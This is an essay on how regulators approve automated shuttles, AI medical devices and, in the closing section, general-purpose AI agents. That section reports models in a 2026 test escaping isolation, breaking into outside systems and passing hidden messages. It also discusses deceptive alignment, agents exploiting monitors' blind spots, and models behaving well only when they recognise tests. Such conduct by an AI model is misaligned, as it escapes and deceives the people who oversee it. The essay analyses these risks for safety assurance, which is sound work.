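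Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves, and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. A service with no driver on board also needs a licensed operator. The safety principles that will guide these decisions are in draft, and the government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN group in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. For example, when a vehicle like the shuttle has to give up its journey, it must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

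The United States still relies on self-certification, but a shuttle without a brake pedal would probably need an exemption, because some federal standards assume that a vehicle has a driver's controls. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency used to set any conditions on an exemption once, for the whole life of the vehicle. It can now issue an "operational authorization" that fits what the automated driving system can currently do, and widen or change it later.

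As a result, NHTSA would review the shuttle and could limit where it runs, yet a manufacturer could install the same ADS in an ordinary minibus, keep the pedals and sell it without any federal review of how it drives. NHTSA could close this gap with performance requirements for automated driving, but according to its July notice, it has only begun to develop them.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

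US medical regulation is stricter on paper, since the FDA must authorise most moderate- and high-risk devices before they go on sale. The riskiest devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide scientific evidence, typically from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Nearly all AI devices instead use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

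Under 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness and test data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. When no suitable predicate exists, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to assess a device of low or moderate risk through the "De Novo" route. If the FDA authorizes the device, later manufacturers can use it as their predicate.

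Approving a new device by comparing it with an earlier one, its predicate, saves a great deal of repeated work. A company that makes a slightly better blood pressure cuff would gain little from a new trial of whether measuring blood pressure is useful. But small differences can add up. Suppose the first device finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept each new device if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth device after it could find only 80% and still have passed every comparison. A reviewer can prevent this by comparing each device with the first one as well as with its predicate.

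The predicate may also work in a completely different way. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices had a non-AI predicate. Equivalence is then hard to judge, because the older device's record contains nothing about how a trained network fails.

A 510(k)-style rule would let the shuttle's developer cite a similar shuttle in another town. That would be weak evidence, since even Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely from city to city.

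### How much testing AI devices had

Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford (2021) used the FDA's public summaries to examine the evidence behind 130 AI devices that the agency had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which test a device on data that hospitals had already collected. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site.

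Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked at 521 authorisations in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*.

| Published clinical evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 226 | 43% |
| Retrospective | 144 | 28% |
| Prospective, including randomised trials | 148 | 28% |
| Randomised trials alone | 22 | 4% |

A manufacturer may have given the FDA evidence that it did not publish, so 43% is an upper estimate of how many devices had no clinical testing at all. Retrospective tests are also useful for some purposes. The shuttle's 10,000 recorded crossings, for example, measure the detector's miss rate well. But retrospective tests can't show how people respond to a device. A tool that correctly marks tumours on stored scans may still do harm if radiologists begin to look less carefully at the scans it leaves unmarked, and only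 a study of the tool in use would reveal this.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 were subject to 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls mostly affected devices with no reported clinical validation.

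About 6% of the devices had therefore been recalled, but recalls can overstate or understate harm. Many concern faults that a software update can fix before anyone is hurt. A device that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because each miss looks like ordinary bad luck. The timing of recalls is more informative than the total. Better testing might have found a fault that appears in the first year, although new devices also get closer attention. The link between recalls and missing validation is only a correlation, since a device used in thousands of hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than one used in very few.

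Criticism of 510(k) is much older than these devices. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked for advice, concluded that a comparison with earlier devices can't establish that a new one is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. The FDA replied that it opposed eliminating the process but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, dismissed the report. Neither answered the committee's logical point that equivalence to a device nobody properly tested proves very little. Their practical case for keeping the process was stronger, because full trials for thousands of modest changes a year would delay useful devices and use up reviewers' time.

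### Does approval move the uncertainty onto the road?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises the EU's 2022 regulation more broadly, building on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are hard to inspect: companies keep them secret, outsiders lack the skills to read them, and machine learning can produce models too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds that a vehicle's behaviour also emerges from its encounters with an open environment, so nobody can fully inspect it in a laboratory.

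Regulators have responded by limiting where the vehicles may drive, testing how the whole system behaves instead of how its parts work, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty. The vehicle and the rules keep changing after deployment, and the public become subjects in an experiment with no clear end.

This is largely right as a description. The shuttles would need 25 years of driving to show that they meet their target, and no authority can wait that long. Some regulators say much the same in more favourable terms. NHTSA defends issuing authorisations that it can change by arguing that fixed terms can't keep up with a technology that often starts in a small area and then expands. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive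 validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

It is not clear that keeping all autonomous vehicles off the road until their makers had removed the uncertainty about their safety would have been safer. Human drivers would have had about 55 more serious-injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the same distance, so people would have been hurt under that rule too. However, nobody could have known this figure in advance, and another company's cars might have done worse than human drivers.

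Authorities can still decide how large the experiment is. Suppose a new shuttle type has one serious collision per million km, ten times the target rate, and each vehicle drives 60,000 km a year. The authority needs three collisions before it can be fairly sure that something is wrong, and then takes a month to stop the service.

| Shuttles in service | Time until three collisions | Further collisions while the authority acts |
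|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| 1,500 | 12 days | 7.5 |

The first three collisions happen whatever the size of the fleet. The larger fleet does its extra damage while the authority is still reacting. This is a good argument for a limit like the EU's 1,500 vehicles, and for a much lower one at first. It is also an argument for tracking events that don't injure anyone, such as interventions by the shuttle's monitor.

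None of this answers Eriksson's point about consent. Unlike a passenger, a child who lives on a shuttle's route does not choose to encounter it. In a 2024 survey that Consumer Reports cites, 52% of US adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles use local roads, and 21% did not. The EU regulation allows such decisions, but a town can make them well only if someone gives it the evidence.

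### Can the assessor say no?

Rules that depend on a safety case also depend heavily on the person who assesses it. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become an unreviewed "self-attestation", and asks NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. An assessor may lack the skill to find a flaw, or may find one and have reasons not to report it, and these two problems are easy to confuse.

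An audit of a manufacturer's quality system can miss fraud, as a case from medicine shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone until 2010, while the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. The manufacturer knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such an inspector had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. European law now requires unannounced audits of device makers at least once every five years. The UN rules also include an audit of the manufacturer's management system, so the tests the authority chooses itself are an important safeguard.

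The best evidence on independence comes from pollution control. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

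European vehicle approval still resembles the old system in Gujarat, because the manufacturer selects and pays the technical service. Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy, at least where several services are competent. Checking assessors by repeating their work would be harder, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety case deals adequately with heavy spray, whereas an engineer can simply measure a chimney's emissions again. An authority could instead plant a known flaw in a sample safety case and see which assessors find it, which would also test their skill.

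Manufacturers and many officials see the flexible approach as a strength. OICA, the international association of carmakers, welcomed how the UN rules connect different certification systems. AAMVA (2026), which represents the US officials who license drivers and register vehicles, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Their view is reasonable, because a fixed list of tests written in 2026 would soon be out of date, and manufacturers would design vehicles to pass those tests.

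But flexible rules require more capable reviewers than fixed ones, and engineers who know enough to challenge a learned pedestrian detector can usually earn more building them. The shuttle's approval authority may have only a few engineers, none of whom has reviewed such a system. It could hire outside experts, share reviewers with other countries or limit the first approval to a few vehicles while its staff learn. If it still can't follow the argument, it should refuse approval, because the developer has to justify the safety case to someone who understands it.

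## Keeping approval valid after changes and incidents

An authority approves the product it assessed. After that, the shuttle's developer will keep changing the software, the town may want a second route, and daily service will reveal faults. Each time, someone has to work out how much of the safety case still holds.

### A frozen design

In aviation, a type certificate covers one fixed design, and every aircraft built under it must match that design. When a manufacturer wants to change the design, its engineers first do a change impact analysis to trace which requirements, hazards and tests depend on the altered part. They then repeat only the work on those items. If the change could appreciably affect airworthiness, the regulator must also approve it.

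Suppose the shuttle's developer switches to brakes that need 8 m to stop from 30 km/h instead of 7 m. The supplier has to show again that the brakes respond reliably. The runtime monitor brakes for obstacles within 10 m, so its margin shrinks from 3 m to 2 m, and engineers must recheck its timing. They must also correct the simulator. But the 10,000 recorded crossings remain valid, because the brakes don't affect what the detector finds in an image. Engineers save work when they can show which evidence a change doesn't affect.

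If an aircraft type proves unsafe in service, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of that type, or to operate it differently. A directive takes effect quickly but can repeat the mistake in the original approval. Nine days after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the 737 MAX flight manual for responding to a false activation of MCAS. The directive did not change the software, so it relied on pilots reacting in time, as the original approval had.

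### Why retraining breaks the method

A trained network has no such boundary. Changing one number from 1 to 0.4 enabled the two-neuron network described earlier to detect the toddler, but it also lowered the height above which the network reports every stationary object from 1.5 m to 0.9 m, so the shuttle would start braking for bollards. An engineer can work out these effects for two neurons, but nobody can do so for a detector with millions of weights, all of which may change during retraining.

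An update can improve a detector's total score while making it worse at detecting some groups. Suppose the old detector misses 80 of 10,000 people and the retrained one misses 70. A crossing-by-crossing comparison might show that the new version finds 40 people the old one missed, and misses 30 the old one found. If most of those 30 are cyclists, the update has moved the danger from one group to another. The evidence of an overall improvement is also weak, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time.

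*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* explains that the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stops learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which adapts while it operates and needs extra oversight. The shuttle's detector is learned, so each retrained version is a new frozen design. Keeping approval valid is difficult because there may be a new version every few weeks.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

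In the United States, manufacturers can change a medical device without a new submission if the FDA has already authorised the changes in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA has had explicit legal power to authorise such plans along with devices since December 2022, and it issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It also assesses the risks of the changes, both singly and together. Any change outside the plan needs a fresh review.

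A plan for the shuttle might contain these rules:

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Retraining the detector on images from the same type of camera | Allowed if the main channel misses at most 0.5% of people by day and 2% at dusk, on crossings the developer has never used before |
| Altering the speed beside parked vehicles | Allowed only below the current 15 km/h |
| Raising the rain limit above 10 mm an hour | Needs new approval |
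| Changing the monitor's braking rule | Needs new approval |

The rest of the plan depends on the last rule, because a detector that misses one person in 100 is tolerable only with the monitor.

Small losses could still add up from version to version, as they can along a chain of predicates, so the plan should set its limits relative to the version the authority approved. US law similarly requires a company that cites a device with such a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

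A harmful update can also pass the tests by chance. If each harmful update had a 5% chance of passing and the developer tried 20 of them, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. The FDA reviews the plan but not the results of every update, so the manufacturer has to be strict about its own test failures. The plan also covers only changes that someone foresaw.

UN Regulation 156 has governed software updates for road vehicles since 2021. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, and the system's certificate lasts up to three years. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority whether the approval needs extending or replacing. The vehicle carries an identification number for the approved software, so an inspector can check which version is installed.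 For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation, and if the installation fails, it must return to the previous version or a safe state.

These rules make updates traceable, but they don't require a test of whether the updated vehicle drives well. They also rely on the manufacturer to judge what an update affects, which is difficult when the system has learned components.

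### Testing and releasing an update

Developers usually rerun a set of regression scenarios on every new version. The set contains situations that earlier versions handled correctly, plus a reconstruction of every past incident. The shuttle's set would include the woman who hesitates at the kerb and the dusk crossings that the first detector missed. Passing shows that known faults have not returned, but provides little evidence about whether the new version has introduced others.

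A staged release limits the harm a bad update can do, but it also limits how much the developer can learn. Two shuttles together brake for people about 50 times a month. By the rule of three, a month without the monitor intervening supports only a claim that the main channel misses at most 6% of people. Supporting the 1% claim would take at least six months.

The developer can get results sooner by running the new software on all 20 shuttles in "shadow mode", where it processes the camera images but doesn't control the vehicle. The fleet brakes for people 500 times a month, so it would encounter 300 of these situations in less than three weeks. Shadow mode cannot show how pedestrians would respond to the new version's driving, so the developer still has to follow it with a staged release.

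The safety case also needs updating. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite a survey that found this work mostly manual, costly and error-prone, with impact analyses that tend to be too pessimistic. Their tool takes results from a program that calculates the probability of different outcomes, turns them into a GSN argument and rebuilds the argument whenever the results change. In the full design, each claim would also carry an estimated cost for new evidence. After a change, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and start with the cheapest or most safety-critical repairs.

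So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works during design, and have tried it on a scenario where a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store. A similar tool could warn the shuttle's developer that a claim rests on tests of an old detector, an easy mistake on a busy project, but it could not identify claims that nobody had thought to write.

### How much old mileage counts

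After a change, companies tend to count either all of the earlier mileage or none of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a defensible position in between. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that reviewers' stated views allow. They also include the reviewers' confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old.

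In one example, a vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, which is the basis for assuming 90% confidence that the change of season makes driving no less safe. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

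The paper keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work, but a simplified version of its idea can be applied to the shuttle. After 8.3 million km without a serious collision, the reviewers were 95% confident that the fleet met its target. The developer now installs an update, and the reviewers are 95% confident that it made nothing worse. In the worst case, the two 5% doubts do not overlap and add up to 10%, so confidence in the new version starts at 90%. The first version also started at 90%, so the fleet needs another 8.3 million km, or seven years, to get back to 95%.

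The 8.3 million km driven with the old software replaced about 5 million new ones. Without them, the reviewers would have had a 10% doubt about the old version and a 5% doubt about the update, and the fleet would have needed 13.4 million new km. The benefit levels off because even an unlimited record with the old software would leave the doubt about the update, so the starting confidence could not rise above 95%.

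Frequent updates make it much harder to build confidence from mileage. With an update every three months, the fleet drives 300,000 km between updates, which raises confidence from 95% to only about 95.13%. To keep confidence from falling over successive updates, the reviewers would have to believe that no more than about one update in 800 makes the shuttles worse. It is hard to see what tests could justify that belief. A small fleet's mileage can support a version that stays in service for years, but a version replaced after three months has to be justified by its tests and the monitor.

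Running the shuttle in a second town is closer to the case in the paper, because the software stays the same. Reviewers may reasonably believe that the new route is no more dangerous if it has less rain and fewer children, but not if it passes two schools. In that case, this method gives the old mileage little or no weight. Counting difficult situations can also mislead, because a town with half the rain might have trams, which the shuttle has never encountered.

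### Watching the fleet

UL 4600's safety performance indicators, such as the monthly number of monitor interventions, are useful only if the developer has decided beforehand what to do when an indicator crosses its threshold. For the shuttle, ten interventions in a month might require engineers to review every recording within two days and the shuttles to stop running at dusk until the engineers find the cause.

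Detecting data drift, a change in what the system encounters, can give an earlier warning. Suppose people on electric scooters made up 2% of the test crossings. The developer would expect about ten in a month with 500 crossings, so 25 would almost certainly mean that the streets had changed. The old tests would then no longer match the conditions the system works in, though this would not show that the detector is missing more people. Because the detector cannot count the people it misses, the developer needs a separate count, from the monitor's radar or from staff who check a sample of recordings.

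In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes. If the town gives cyclists priority at a junction where vehicles used to have it, the shuttle must now stop even though its camera image is the same. No statistical check on the images would reveal this, so someone has to read the town's traffic orders. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for AI in service is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

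### What companies must report

Regulators cannot follow every indicator, so they require reports of certain events, as draft UN Regulation 185 does. In the United States, NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. According to NHTSA, the current version dates from April 2025 and took effect that June. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged for now and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

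| Crash involving an automated driving system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | The 15th of the following month |

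The 2025 version dropped an earlier one-day deadline and no longer requires many reports of minor damage or reports for months without a crash. NHTSA estimates that complying takes all companies combined 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the changes do little about crashes that companies fail to report.

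The order's definition of a crash includes collisions that a vehicle contributes to without touching anyone, so it should cover cases like the freeway crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, which Waymo's own comparison leaves out. But the definition requires a physical impact with another road user or with property, so it seems to exclude injuries such as a passenger breaking a hip when the shuttle brakes for no reason.

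NHTSA also declined to ask for fleet mileage or near misses. It says the order is an early warning of defects and that collecting mileage would change the programme's focus. That reasoning is coherent, but without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Leaving out near misses is harder to defend, because the agency will learn of some dangerous faults only after they injure someone, or from the news.

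### Waymo's school-bus recall

In American law, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars did so until the company released new software on 20 August 2025. According to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

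The feature that caused the violations had not changed, so an impact analysis limited to the altered prediction code would have missed the fault. To find it, engineers would have had to trace the new predictions into every function that used them. Waymo's release criteria include compliance with road rules, but its tests before release did not detect the fault.

Waymo responded quickly by the standards of other industries. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Waymo corrected all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that first case. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so it had no crash to report under the federal order. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason the agency opened its investigation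 on 17 October.

Violations continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The recall had addressed one cause of the hazard, but the worker's answer was a different cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March.

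On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

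Waymo also kept its cars running while it knew about the problem. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused to comply, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend a fleet that it knows is breaking a traffic law.

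Waymo has since used such restrictions in other cases. When it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving after a fault involving closed construction zones. An authority could write such restrictions into the approval, so that a known violation automatically narrows the operating domain until the developer has shown that the correction works.

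Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Human drivers do this often, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But unlike one person's failure to stop, a software fault is present in every car that runs the release. The UN rules also use a careful driver as the standard, and a careful driver would have stopped.

### Cruise's lost permit

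Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its permission to operate in California mainly because of what it failed to tell the authorities. In August 2023 the state had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). According to Cruise's recall report, the car tried to pull over because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

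Cruise met officials the next day. In its suspension order, California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the second movement, which the department learned about from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

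Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account, finding that staff had meant to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. The staff still did not tell the officials about the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

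No realistic trial before the permit would have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Hazard analysis would have been more likely to reveal it. The software treated pulling over as the safe response, and an analyst who asked when pulling over could be dangerous might well have thought of a person under the car.

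Under the permit, California also relied on the company to report its own accidents fully, and had no independent way to check. NHTSA has since declined to require outside verification of crash reports, because it would delay them and the agency can investigate further when it needs to. That is sensible for thousands of minor collisions. But when an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian, automatically sending the authority the complete recording would add little burden, and with it California would have seen the dragging on the first day.

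## Applying the methods to general-purpose AI

The shuttle's pedestrian detector performs one task, and its developer can describe the conditions in which it has to work. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a poem, a contract or a computer program. When connected to tools, it becomes an agent that can open files, run code and use the internet for hours without a person approving each step.

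If the shuttle's developer uses such an agent to review the monitor's recordings and correct faults in the driving software, the developer needs a safety case for only that use. The model's supplier needs a safety case for everything its customers might do with the model, which is much harder to make.

### Bounding the use

The shuttle's developer can limit what the agent does. The agent may read recordings and propose changes to the detector's software, but it can't alter the monitor or send anything to a shuttle. Engineers can test each limit, much as they can check a rain limit. But the limits apply only to the agent's actions. Nobody can set ranges for everything a recording or an instruction might contain, so the agent has no operational design domain like the shuttle's.

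The supplier of a general-purpose AI system cannot list all its uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a general-purpose tool's hazards depend on how people use it, so its protections have to work in all circumstances. They add that such a tool should have stronger assurance than any single application, because it will face more demands.

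The shuttle's developer may not control which version of the model it uses either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that applications often depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. An aircraft manufacturer would not accept a part whose design could change this way. The shuttle's developer can insist on a fixed version and treat each new version like a retrained detector.

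### Listing the hazards

A functional hazard assessment starts from a list of functions. No complete list exists for a general-purpose model, because its developers discover many of its capabilities only after training. Instead, they usually start from threat models, which describe how a model might contribute to a disaster. In one, the model helps someone make a biological weapon. In another, called deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

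Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare threat models to hazardous events in safety engineering, but find it unclear which events a developer should include. A list of catastrophes leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological damage a flattering chatbot might do.

STPA starts from a control diagram instead, so it suits agents better. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a hypothetical company whose internal agent might try to leak data. Mylius identified unsafe control actions, traced some to their causes, and concluded that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is one study of one imagined system, so it is stronger evidence that STPA can be applied than that it finds more hazards than other methods.

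An incident in July 2026 shows what such a diagram would have to include. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another used these files to exchange messages, and the service also gave them a route to the internet.

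A diagram of the intended design would have shown no link between the agents. To find one, an analyst would have had to ask what else the package service could carry. A fault tree could also have been misleading if it had treated the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet as independent, because it would have multiplied their failure probabilities even though one service could defeat both. This is a common-cause failure, like heavy spray blinding both of the shuttle's channels.

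### Grading by capability

Developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models grade them by what they can do, as in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues see these levels as a possible counterpart to integrity levels, but note that industry standards usually support integrity levels, whereas the companies set their own capability levels under voluntary commitments.

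ASIL D sets a numerical limit on dangerous hardware failures, whereas a capability level generally requires stronger safeguards without stating how often they may fail, so a reviewer has no number to compare the evidence with.

The older approach still works for the shuttle developer's agent. A mistake in the detector's code could kill someone, but engineers who test each change before release have a good chance of catching it. If the agent could release software by itself, the same model would need a higher grade. The supplier can't grade the model this way because it doesn't know which safeguards each customer will have.

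### Trusting the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby, who also developed Assurance 2.0, start from the principle that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any critical component. They consider this infeasible for AI, so they want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure. They call this the "dependability" perspective, as opposed to a "trustworthiness" perspective, which claims some assurance for the AI itself. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems will need both.

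The shuttle's runtime monitor is a guard of this kind, and the software agent can have one too. A short conventional program can reject any change to the monitor's files. The program works no matter how capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't alter it or persuade someone to switch it off.

Guards are also useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce. In one example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a language model translates a written requirement into a formal notation. A verification tool analyses the result and returns any errors, and the model tries again until the translation passes. The check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its answer, but it covers only the formal version, so a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the original requirement.

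Free text is much harder to guard. No short program can determine whether an answer about chemistry will help a student or a poisoner, so the guard needs AI as well. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a design that uses three language models, one of them to validate the output, and see little basis for assurance beyond the models' diversity.

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000, and a second model monitoring it misses one attempt in 100. If the monitor is equally likely to miss every kind of attempt, one harmful attempt gets through per million tasks. If 10% of the attempts exploit a blind spot that both models share, the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so about 11 get through. An agent deliberately avoiding detection would make only attempts that exploit the blind spot, and the monitor would stop none of them.

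Human reviewers are a weak substitute, because they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby described language models as having no model of the world and expected frequent failures. That part of their argument is now outdated, because OpenAI has since used 10,000 agents together to solve the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But the case for guards still applies to competent AI. It depends on nobody being able to predict what the AI will do, and a more capable agent can do more damage when a prediction is wrong.

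### Gathering failure rates

The shuttle's developer can estimate a miss rate from recorded crossings because pedestrians don't search for the detector's weaknesses, but people who want to misuse a language model do search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful request in 10,000. Someone who automatically sends 10,000 varied requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then publish the wording that worked. The safeguard may then fail almost every time for anyone who copies that wording.

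The supplier can watch for the attempts. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts, which could reveal a campaign that no single conversation would. A useful measure would then be how long an attacker can continue before someone intervenes, much as security evaluators rate a chip by the effort needed to break it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. But suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support a rate of at most one in 100. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour, however many tests it passes. The developer also has to estimate the share of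 tests the model recognises, usually from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in 2025 that a training method reduced covert misbehaviour in tests from over 10% to under 1%. But the models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the reduction. Even a true rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases of covert misbehaviour in a million similar situations.

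For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby combine conservative Bayesian inference with a gradual release. If engineers start with strong confidence in the design, a period of operation without failures can support a prediction for a period about ten times as long, and they can justify service one year at a time. For example, if the first few copies will run for a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failures may be enough to begin service. That year's record then helps to justify the next year.

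Neither part transfers well to a general-purpose model. The strong initial belief comes from understanding the design, and that understanding is missing for these models. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for this reason. Models also reach the public quickly. If a million people each use a new model for an hour a day, it accumulates 100,000 hours of use in less than two and a half hours. A slow release would restore some of the benefit, but only if the supplier kept the same model long enough to use the record.

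### Arguing from evidence about the model

Frontier developers and government safety institutes have mostly built their safety cases around the model itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) urged companies to write such cases and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories. The table adds a possible defeater for each.

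| Argument | Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | A determined user gets more out of the model than the testers did |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | The model finds a route that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but won't | It recognised the tests |
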